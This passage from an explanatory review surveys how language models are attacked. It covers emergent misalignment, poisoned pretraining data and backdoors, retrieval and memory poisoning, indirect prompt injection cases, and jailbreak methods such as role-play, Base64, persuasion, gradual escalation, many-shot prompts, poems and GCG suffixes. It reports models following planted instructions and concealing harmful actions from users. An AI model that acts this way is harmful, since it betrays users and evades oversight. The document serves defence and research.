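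This suggests that the bad examples draw on something the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many villains, and the easiest way for a model to predict a series of bad answers may be to write as one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Nadaf (2026), supports this idea. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the model's activations and removed them throughout fine-tuning, using the same kind of subtraction that removes a refusal direction. The share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned.

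Nadaf also tried to repair models after the bad fine-tuning by editing their weights, but three such edits failed to remove the tendency. If that holds for other models, a vendor would have to intervene during that training. The evidence so far is one preprint by a single author.

The shift is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a fine-tuned model may answer some questions badly and others well, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning could partly predict which. A tester who asks only a few innocent questions could therefore pick ones the model still answers well. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but none clearly taught the narrow task without the broad effect.

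Emergent misalignment is of little use to an attacker who wants forbidden information, because the attacker can remove refusal directly with ten examples. It matters more for sabotage and accidents. For example, a software company that fine-tunes a model on its own old code, including the security holes, might accidentally change how the model treats customers.

### Finding the poison

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides defences against poisoning into those used before, during and after training. Before training, developers can filter out suspicious documents, but the filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. If it caught 99% of the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues planted, 5,000 would remain, twice the number in their smallest test. Documents that state a false fact in ordinary prose also give a filter little to detect, and they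 contain no rare string when the trigger is a common file path.

Current filters mostly score whole pages, so a planted comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Graf and colleagues recommend judging text by its source instead. A developer could strip out comments, trust pages less if anyone can post on them without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat additions with suspicion. Website owners could help by requiring a login to comment. Most of the pages with comments used WordPress, so a change to that program would protect many of them.

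During training, a developer can limit the influence of examples that look unreliable. After training, the developer can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, look for neurons that behave abnormally, or train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, but only slowly. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on clean data can be ineffective in large models.

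Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can then study both the data and the model. The developer does have more time and information, but it has to search for a trigger that the attacker already knows and that could be any phrase.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command before any harm occurs, and software can block the command, run it in an isolated environment or ask the user to confirm it. They did not test these measures against their own backdoor. The approach also suits actions better than text, since a classifier that misses a harmful answer in an ordinary chat would also miss it after a trigger.

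### The missing real-world case

All of this evidence comes from experiments. Souly and colleagues poisoned models with up to 13 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues poisoned models with up to 4 billion, and Graf and colleagues worked on saved copies of web pages. Researchers also fine-tuned commercial models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and one of Anthropic's Claude models, but only for their own tests. None of these researchers poisoned the pretraining of a leading model in public use, so a sceptic can fairly call that threat hypothetical.

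The sceptic can also reasonably argue that attackers may have little reason to poison training data. A person who wants a forbidden answer today gains nothing by planting comments, waiting for a developer to collect them and train a model, and hoping that the backdoor survives. Nor can the attacker test the backdoor until the model is released. Anthropic says of its own result that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because getting any chosen page into the training data is harder than making that page longer.

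This argument is weaker against patient attackers, such as a government trying to compromise the agents another country's engineers will use in two years. The absence of a known case is also poor evidence here, because a successful backdoor stays inactive until someone uses the trigger and does not change ordinary test scores. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but acknowledge they could not afford to check. They also do not know how the poison would be affected by the extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining.

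Fine-tuning raises the strongest concern, because researchers have used the same interface as customers to remove a commercial model's refusals and give it a jailbreak backdoor. For pretraining, they have shown that poisoned data can enter a dataset and, in separate experiments on small models, that a backdoor can last until the model is in use. Nobody in these studies has shown both with the same poisoned data.

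## Altering the data a deployed model reads

Poisoned data that a deployed model reads takes effect as soon as the software fetches it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. An attacker who edits a web page can influence an assistant that opens it an hour later, without changing the model's weights. Removing the page ends the attack unless the assistant has already acted on the text or stored it.

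These attacks are possible because the model receives what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". A database can take a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it stores the name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model has no second channel, so a label marking a web page as untrusted is only more text for it to interpret.

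### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

A falsehood planted in the data a model reads can change its answers. Suppose someone with a login to the rail company's rulebook writes that dogs travel free, and the assistant repeats this to a customer. This is data manipulation but not a jailbreak, because no safeguard concerns dog fares. If the same person adds a false exemption for ticket inspectors, the assistant may issue travel codes without the staff number it is supposed to require, which is a jailbreak. A falsehood can defeat a safeguard only if the safeguard depends on a fact that the model looks up.

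A planted instruction can change what the model does. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two attempts in court documents. Lawyers in Brazil added an instruction telling the court's AI system to contest their petition only superficially, but the system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and he lost his electronic filing privileges. The paper also describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers exposed and that can no longer be exploited. A single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data, even if the user never opened the email.

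EchoLeak was a jailbreak because it got past protections for private data. The court cases are harder to classify. Asking whether a safeguard forbids the resulting action is more useful than asking whether the model obeyed an instruction in a document. Developers now train models to ignore such instructions, so one could argue that obeying one is a jailbreak, but "jailbreak" and "successful prompt injection" would then mean the same thing for every model with this training.

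### A few texts among millions

The rail company's assistant retrieves rules from its rulebook through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the few texts most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. To change an answer, an attacker has to write a text that the software will select and that will lead the model to the wrong answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested planting texts in a searchable collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. With five planted texts per question, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, compared with less than 70% for each of five earlier methods. The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the collection, but this percentage is misleading because they only have to compete with the few other texts that the search selects for the model to read.

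*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the 2024 attack works only when the software retrieves more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Five planted texts can fill the list if the software retrieves five, but they are too few if it retrieves 20 and eight of those are correct. A fact that appears on hundreds of pages is therefore safer from this attack than one that appears in a single paragraph of a rulebook.

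The models in the 2024 study are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when their sources disagree. That does not help if every retrieved text repeats the same falsehood. The study also tested two defenses, paraphrasing and a filter for text with unusually high perplexity, and found both insufficient.

### Instructions from strangers

Greshake and colleagues (2023) helped define indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one demonstration, which used a search application built on GPT-4, they hid one instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article and linked a second to a particular search term, so the attack could continue from another source. Another instruction worked even though they had encoded it as a string that people can't read at a glance. They also put an instruction in an image.

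Attackers now target real systems through the data they read. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Researchers from the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for hidden text addressed to AI systems. According to HeadTopics, they found 2,281 cases in bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. About 67% came from development teams instructing or coordinating their own agents. Another 43 cases, or 2%, were attacks on other people's agents, most often meant to steal passwords and similar credentials.

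The researchers replayed those 43 attacks on five models. Four never complied, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed the instructions in eight of the attacks. A business sorting thousands of bug reports is likely to choose such a model because it is cheap to run. The replay used fixed attacks, so it does not show how the other four models would do against someone who kept rewriting the text.

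### Poisoned memory

Spargo's *The hidden security risks of using AI agents for everyday tasks* lists memory poisoning among the dangers of agents that save notes for later tasks. If an agent saves a sentence that an attacker planted on a page, deleting the page no longer ends the attack.

Suppose the rail company's staff use an agent to handle email. A stranger emails that the company has already approved all refunds to a certain account, and the agent saves this as a note. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to process the month's refunds. The software adds the note to the agent's input as one of its own records, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. The employee never saw the email, and a check of that day's messages would find nothing wrong.

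A planted note affects everyone who shares the memory it is stored in. This may be only the customer whose account holds the note, or the whole refunds team if they share a memory. An agent can also pass a planted instruction to other agents in its messages.

Tests that end after one task cannot measure this delayed effect. One large study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), gave each agent only one turn, though the agent could use several tools during that turn.

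### A competition to hijack agents

Gray Swan worked with AI companies and government institutes to run the competition behind that study. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the attacker could fill in one part of an email, file, web page or tool result. To win, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, not mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

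Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

One template, which presented the situation as a simulation and the attacker's text as its control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. NIST also reports that attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and not the other way round.

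Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. They gave attackers more information than an attacker would normally have, including the earlier conversation and the exact action the agent had to take, so they treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date from 2025, and most ran with reasoning mode off. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested later, was vulnerable to 16% of a selected set of successful attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

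### What a rate over 15 attacks means

The best public comparison of newer models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports by December 2026. Its prompt-injection scores give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks compromises an agent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says the 15 attacks are all different. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica. Open-weight models generally did worse. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3%.

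If attacks were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Setting this equal to 0.023 for Gemini 4 Argon gives *p* = 1 − 0.977^(1/15), or about 0.16%, against about 17.4% for Nemotron. Nemotron's score over 15 attacks is 41 times Argon's, but its implied rate per attack is about 112 times Argon's. The gap is smaller over 15 attacks because no score can exceed 100%.

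The independence assumption can be checked on models with published rates for both one attempt and several. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes such rates for two Claude models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for a third on another Gray Swan benchmark. The last column shows the rate the formula predicts for several attempts, given the rate for one.

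| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula overstates the attacker's chances in every row, and by more as the number of attempts grows. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so repeated failures suggest the attacker has picked a hard one. If 37% of scenarios resisted every available attack, no number of attempts could raise the success rate above 63%. Different attacks may also share a template and fail for the same reason.

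The per-attempt rates calculated for Argon and Nemotron are probably too low. For Opus 5, the formula converts a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts to 0.13% per attempt, but the measured rate was 0.2%. The formula also doesn't account for attackers improving. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan warned that they increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

A low score also applies only to the attacks tested. The long business tasks in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, may expose weaknesses that shorter tests miss. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to achieve successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but the company has an interest in promoting it, and Gray Swan also recorded successful attacks on that model, at a rate of 2.5%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also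 makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

### Separating trusted text from untrusted text

Defenders can try to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. Microsoft uses "spotlighting" to set untrusted text apart from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This still relies on the model to treat that text as data. Microsoft's FIDES instead applies fixed rules outside the model to control where information may flow and what untrusted text can influence.

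Such rules are more reliable, but some tasks require an agent to act on a stranger's text. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the amount and account number have to come from the invoice. A strict rule would block the payment, while a looser one might let the agent pay a forged invoice.

A filter that removes suspicious text has a similar drawback. In the GitHub study, teams wrote about 36 hidden messages to their own agents for every attack. Deleting all hidden text addressed to AI systems would stop those attacks but also disrupt many teams' ordinary work.

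Anthropic combines checks on what the model reads with a separate classifier for risky actions. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test, attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.70% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. If the scenarios are a random sample, the true success rate with the safeguards could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

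### Limiting and confirming actions

Limits on tools restrict what an attacker can do even after fooling the model. An assistant that only summarises email does not need permission to send or delete it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, calls it "excessive agency" when an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.

Removing tools makes an agent less useful, since an agent that cannot send email cannot answer it. Removing only the obvious tools may also leave a way to leak data. An agent that can read private files and open web addresses can put private data in an address that the attacker's server records.

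Asking the user to confirm actions lets an agent keep access to its tools, but it takes up the user's time. Someone who has to approve 50 harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. The agent's description of an action may also be false, because a hijacked model can invent a plausible reason for it. The software should therefore write the confirmation message from the actual command, including the recipient and the amount.

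None of these measures protects much against planted falsehoods. If the rulebook wrongly says that dogs travel free, the assistant can obey every instruction correctly, use no tools beyond its search and still mislead the customer. The company has to keep earlier versions of the rulebook and control who can edit it. The software can record the source of each note in the assistant's memory, so that a stranger's claim still carries a warning weeks later. It can also let users delete notes they don't recognise.

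Willison (2026) wrote in June that developers' training appeared to make injection much harder. He described an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had standing rules against revealing credentials in response to anything in an email. It had withstood 6,000 attempts. He still advised against deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

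## Manipulating how a model interprets a request

Social engineering attacks need only an ordinary account, because the attacker writes to the model directly. Someone who plants text in an email, by contrast, has to wait for another person's assistant to read it.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why wording can defeat safety training. One is competing objectives, which arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. In one attack, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase, so the most likely continuation is an answer.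 The attack stopped working when the researchers changed the phrase to "Hello!". Prefilling exploits the same tendency, but the caller uses the software to write the opening words of the reply instead of asking the model for them.

Another attack banned the words that usually appear in refusals. When the researchers reversed the rules, for example by telling the model to consider apologising, it gave no harmful replies.

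Their other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests it has never learned to refuse. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64, and it answered some Base64 requests that it would have refused in English. The attack worked best when the researchers asked for the reply in Base64 too.

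Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and on 317 more that GPT-4 generated. Their new attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% overall. Those models are several generations old, and the researchers counted any on-topic reply as a success without checking its accuracy.

Later papers still attribute jailbreaks to gaps in safety training or to competing objectives, where another goal outweighs safety, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these explanations a hypothesis and considers the specific causes poorly understood. If a model answers because its safety training never covered a certain kind of text, adding examples of that kind should help. If it answers because of competing objectives, it may represent the request as harmful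 and comply anyway. This second explanation better fits the finding that some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal direction but leave its harmfulness direction in place.

Many attacks draw on both. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea that a model can resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, since a more capable model understands more kinds of disguised requests. In their view, safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

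### Roles and fiction

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to speak as a character, often one with no rules, or to continue a story in which someone explains forbidden information. The fiction makes it unclear whether the refusal policy still applies. Models have to write villains and crime novels for honest users, so a developer can't simply train them to refuse whenever a character does something illegal.

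The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that ChatGPT users shared on social media. According to Wei and colleagues, it exploited the model's instruction-following through many rules for playing the character. Users also had the model start its replies with the character's name, which made a refusal in the assistant's usual voice less likely.

Companies patch prompts that become famous. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted published techniques instead of copying them, because they believed a technique keeps working after its exact wording stops working. *AI Security Leaderboard* is their full report on FAR.AI's tests. Role-play alone may not achieve much, even against a weak model. In Giarrusso and colleagues' experiment with students, impersonation succeeded in less than a fifth of conversations.

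### Persuasion

Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science and had a language model rewrite harmful requests using them. With ten tries per request, the rewritten versions succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are now outdated, and the study did not establish whether the same techniques work on newer ones.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on GPT-4o mini, using seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They asked the model either to insult the user or to help make a drug, and matched each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini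 Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025).

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances, overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | With persuasion |
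|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Persuasion had an effect overall even though the models sometimes identified flattery in their reasoning. The gain was smaller than the roughly 40 points in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and different requests, so the difference can't be attributed to either change alone.

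The control prompts contained none of the seven principles, yet their compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice the average gain from persuasion. The control for social proof, for instance, described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses, and the one for scarcity was written as a request between computer programs. Ordinary framing may therefore matter more than the psychological principle. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

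The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so the results apply to borderline requests. Persuasion roughly doubled the odds of compliance, from 0.55 to 1.05. If it also doubled the odds for a request that a model answers once in 1,000 tries, the model would still answer about twice in 1,000. The experiment included no such requests, so it can't show whether persuasion would more than double the odds for them.

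### Gradual escalation

Commitment had the largest effect in that study and is the simplest form of gradual escalation. Microsoft researchers described a longer form, called Crescendo, in 2024. The attacker starts with a harmless question, then repeatedly asks the model to build on its last answer. Someone who wants the rail company's assistant to explain ticket forgery might start with the history of railway fraud, ask why one famous forgery fooled the inspectors, and then ask for more about the paper the forger used.

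Each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, and a conversation full of helpful answers makes another helpful answer more likely. A filter that checks only the newest message may find nothing wrong, which is one reason Timm and colleagues recommend filters that check the whole conversation.

Escalation used to require a patient person, but Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) automated it in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They had four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, hold multi-turn conversations with nine widely used target models, and they report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests.

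That percentage equals 68 out of 70, so it seems to count a request as successful if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a fully harmful answer. It doesn't mean that a typical conversation succeeded 97% of the time. The result is better evidence that attackers can easily automate this work than that any particular target is weak. It also means that a developer can't rely on attackers lacking skill or time.

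### Long runs of examples

Anil and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which is useful when someone supplies 20 sample translations and wants a 21st in the same style. In the same way, the invented exchanges can lead a model to answer the attacker's question.

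The attack worked better with more examples, so it became practical only once models could accept very long inputs. Extra safety training increased the number of examples an attacker needed but did not remove the effect. Shortening the permitted input would greatly inconvenience honest users, because people use long inputs to ask about contracts, books and large programs.

### Poems and codes

Wei's Base64 attack changed how a request was written without changing its meaning. Translation, Morse code, deliberate misspelling and splitting a word into pieces work the same way. The model must still be able to read the altered request, so attackers can't keep adding transformations. In their tests, Timm and colleagues applied at most one at a time because chains of them tended to produce prompts that the models could not parse.

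A harmful request can also be disguised while remaining easy to read. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems in English or Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano gave none.

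To check that the effect did not depend on their own writing, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse. This is better evidence because each poem can be compared with its prose original. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% to 43.1% across all the models, but the increase varied widely by developer. DeepSeek's models went from 9.9% to 72.0%, OpenAI's from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to the poems than to the prose. The attack is therefore not "universal", at least in the sense of working on most requests to any model.

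Mismatched generalization fits these results well. Safety training consists mostly of prose, so a harmful request resembles it less when written in verse. Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models were safer, perhaps because they were worse at working out what a metaphor referred to. But OpenAI's two open-weight models showed the opposite pattern, with attack success rates of 23.3% for the smaller and 8.9% for the larger, so size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers have not determined whether the attacks succeed because of the metre, the metaphor or the story around the request.

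Three open-weight models judged the replies by majority vote, counting any reply that complied with a harmful request as unsafe, even if it contained little usable detail. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound because they graded conservatively. They also acknowledge that language models used as judges tend to overcount unsafe replies, which would make the rates too high. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judges graded both.

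### Strings that a computer finds

The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces the gibberish suffixes mentioned earlier. The attacker takes an open-weight model, appends a string of filler tokens to a harmful request and picks an agreeable opening for the reply. The attacker then tries to minimize the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that opening.

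Unlike training, GCG lowers the loss by changing the suffix while the model's weights stay fixed. It uses the weights to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. After many rounds, the suffix may look like nonsense to a person but make the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Once the model has agreed, it tends to continue with the request, for the same reason that Wei's cheerful phrase worked.

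A suffix optimised against many requests and several models at once may also work on requests and models that were not part of the search, including hosted models. However, the suffix is gibberish with very high perplexity, so a perplexity filter can often catch it.

Timm and colleagues call a method "dynamic" if it keeps changing an attack according to how the target responds. Some of these methods need only a hosted model's replies, not its weights. They take more effort than sending a prewritten prompt, but can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where prewritten prompts stop working.

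### How far the human comparison goes

The term "social engineering" implies that attackers trick a model the way a caller tricks a bank clerk. Part of that comparison is well supported, because authority, flattery and small prior commitments make people more compliant and had the same effect on several models in the controlled experiments.

It is less certain that they work for the same reason. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human text, which is full of people deferring to experts and helping relatives, and from human raters who reward polite, cooperative replies. This is plausible, but they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Another possibility is that models are more likely to answer in any context where answering would be normal, whether or not it involves social pressure. That would fit the wide spread among the control prompts.

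The comparison fails for much of the rest of the category. A bank clerk wouldn't reveal a customer's balance because a caller read out 40 characters of gibberish, and few would do so because the request rhymed. A clerk probably wouldn't understand a message in Base64, whereas a model is vulnerable because it understands the message and doesn't refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same ability that lets a model copy the format of a table, although it looks a little like peer pressure.

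Meincke and colleagues call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical". Their results support this for the techniques they tested, in that an attacker needs no technical skill to use them. But the description is wrong for typed attacks in general, because the most mechanical ones have nothing to do with human relationships. It would also be poor guidance for a developer, because training a model to be suspicious of flattery and false credentials doesn't stop a request hidden in a code, just as a perplexity filter doesn't stop a polite lie.

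The label is still usable as a name for what the attacker changes, but it does not explain why the message works. Wei's two explanations account for that better because they apply both to an attacker posing as a professor and to a request encoded in Base64.

### Classifiers that ignore the disguise

Developers have to anticipate how people will phrase a request when they train a model for safety. A classifier applied to the model's reply can avoid some of that difficulty, because a recipe for a nerve agent looks much the same whether the user asked for it in prose, verse or gibberish.

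Anthropic built its first system of this kind on a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company generated artificial examples from this list and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it, so it could stop an answer halfway through. Anthropic reports that the output classifier mitigated many common techniques, including many-shot attacks and GCG. An attacker could still try to make the model disguise its answer, and the input classifier was meant to catch such instructions. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

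Anthropic's 2026 exchange classifiers check inputs and outputs together, which was meant to close the gap left by checking them separately. In more than 1,700 hours of testing against the new system, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The final version refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of a plain exchange classifier.

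These results are strong, though they come from the developer. The standard was also hard for attackers to meet, because a technique that got full answers to five of the eight questions would not have counted. The classifiers protect only the subjects on the list. A narrow list keeps the refusal rate low, but protection on all other subjects then depends on the model's own training.

Timm and colleagues recommend using several layers of defense, so that an attack that passes one may still fail at the next. These layers include input and output filters, as well as monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning and activations. A user can ask for a final answer in code, but the model's reasoning need not follow that instruction, so it may show the harmful content more plainly. Filters should also be able to decode common encodings and read text inside images.

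Early studies found that jailbreaking a model often made its answers worse. This effect, called the "jailbreak tax", gave developers some protection, but Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which it disappeared as models became more capable.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how unevenly companies have adopted these defences. Its researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as the missing part of a document. The others add something to the request, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations of these techniques.

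The researchers drew some combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together the rest. The researchers screened each combination on eight requests per domain, retested those that worked on at least half of the eight, and ran those that passed the retest on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. The table shows the results for the newest models, most of which the researchers tested in the week of 13 July 2026.

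| Model | Random combinations that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided ones (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of combinations an attacker would have to try and by the average number of attempts per combination. They assumed that a careful attacker tries each combination eight times and continues to 103 attempts only if at least half of the first eight succeed. If a tenth of the combinations get that far, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts, instead of 103. For chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, this screening cuts the estimated cost from $719 to $102. The formula also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions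 of one trick expose only one weakness.

These prices cover only model use by someone who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. Different assumptions changed the dollar figures but never the models' order.

The expert's combinations succeeded much more often than random ones, but mostly where random ones already often worked, as on Grok and Gemini. This suggests that the expert knew which techniques to leave out and had not found a different kind of weakness.

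The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly in part because the grading missed some successes. A reply counted as harmful only if three automated checks agreed, and human reviewers found that these checks missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They can't have been spread quite evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

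Grading errors do not seem to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviewers read 100 replies each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second check, found no real jailbreaks.

### Why experts succeed where a fixed test finds nothing

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

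The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as stating that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model could carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, apparently with little loss of ability. Claude Fable 5 also had a clean result from FAR.AI, although Amazon had got that model to look for security holes by describing the task as code repair.

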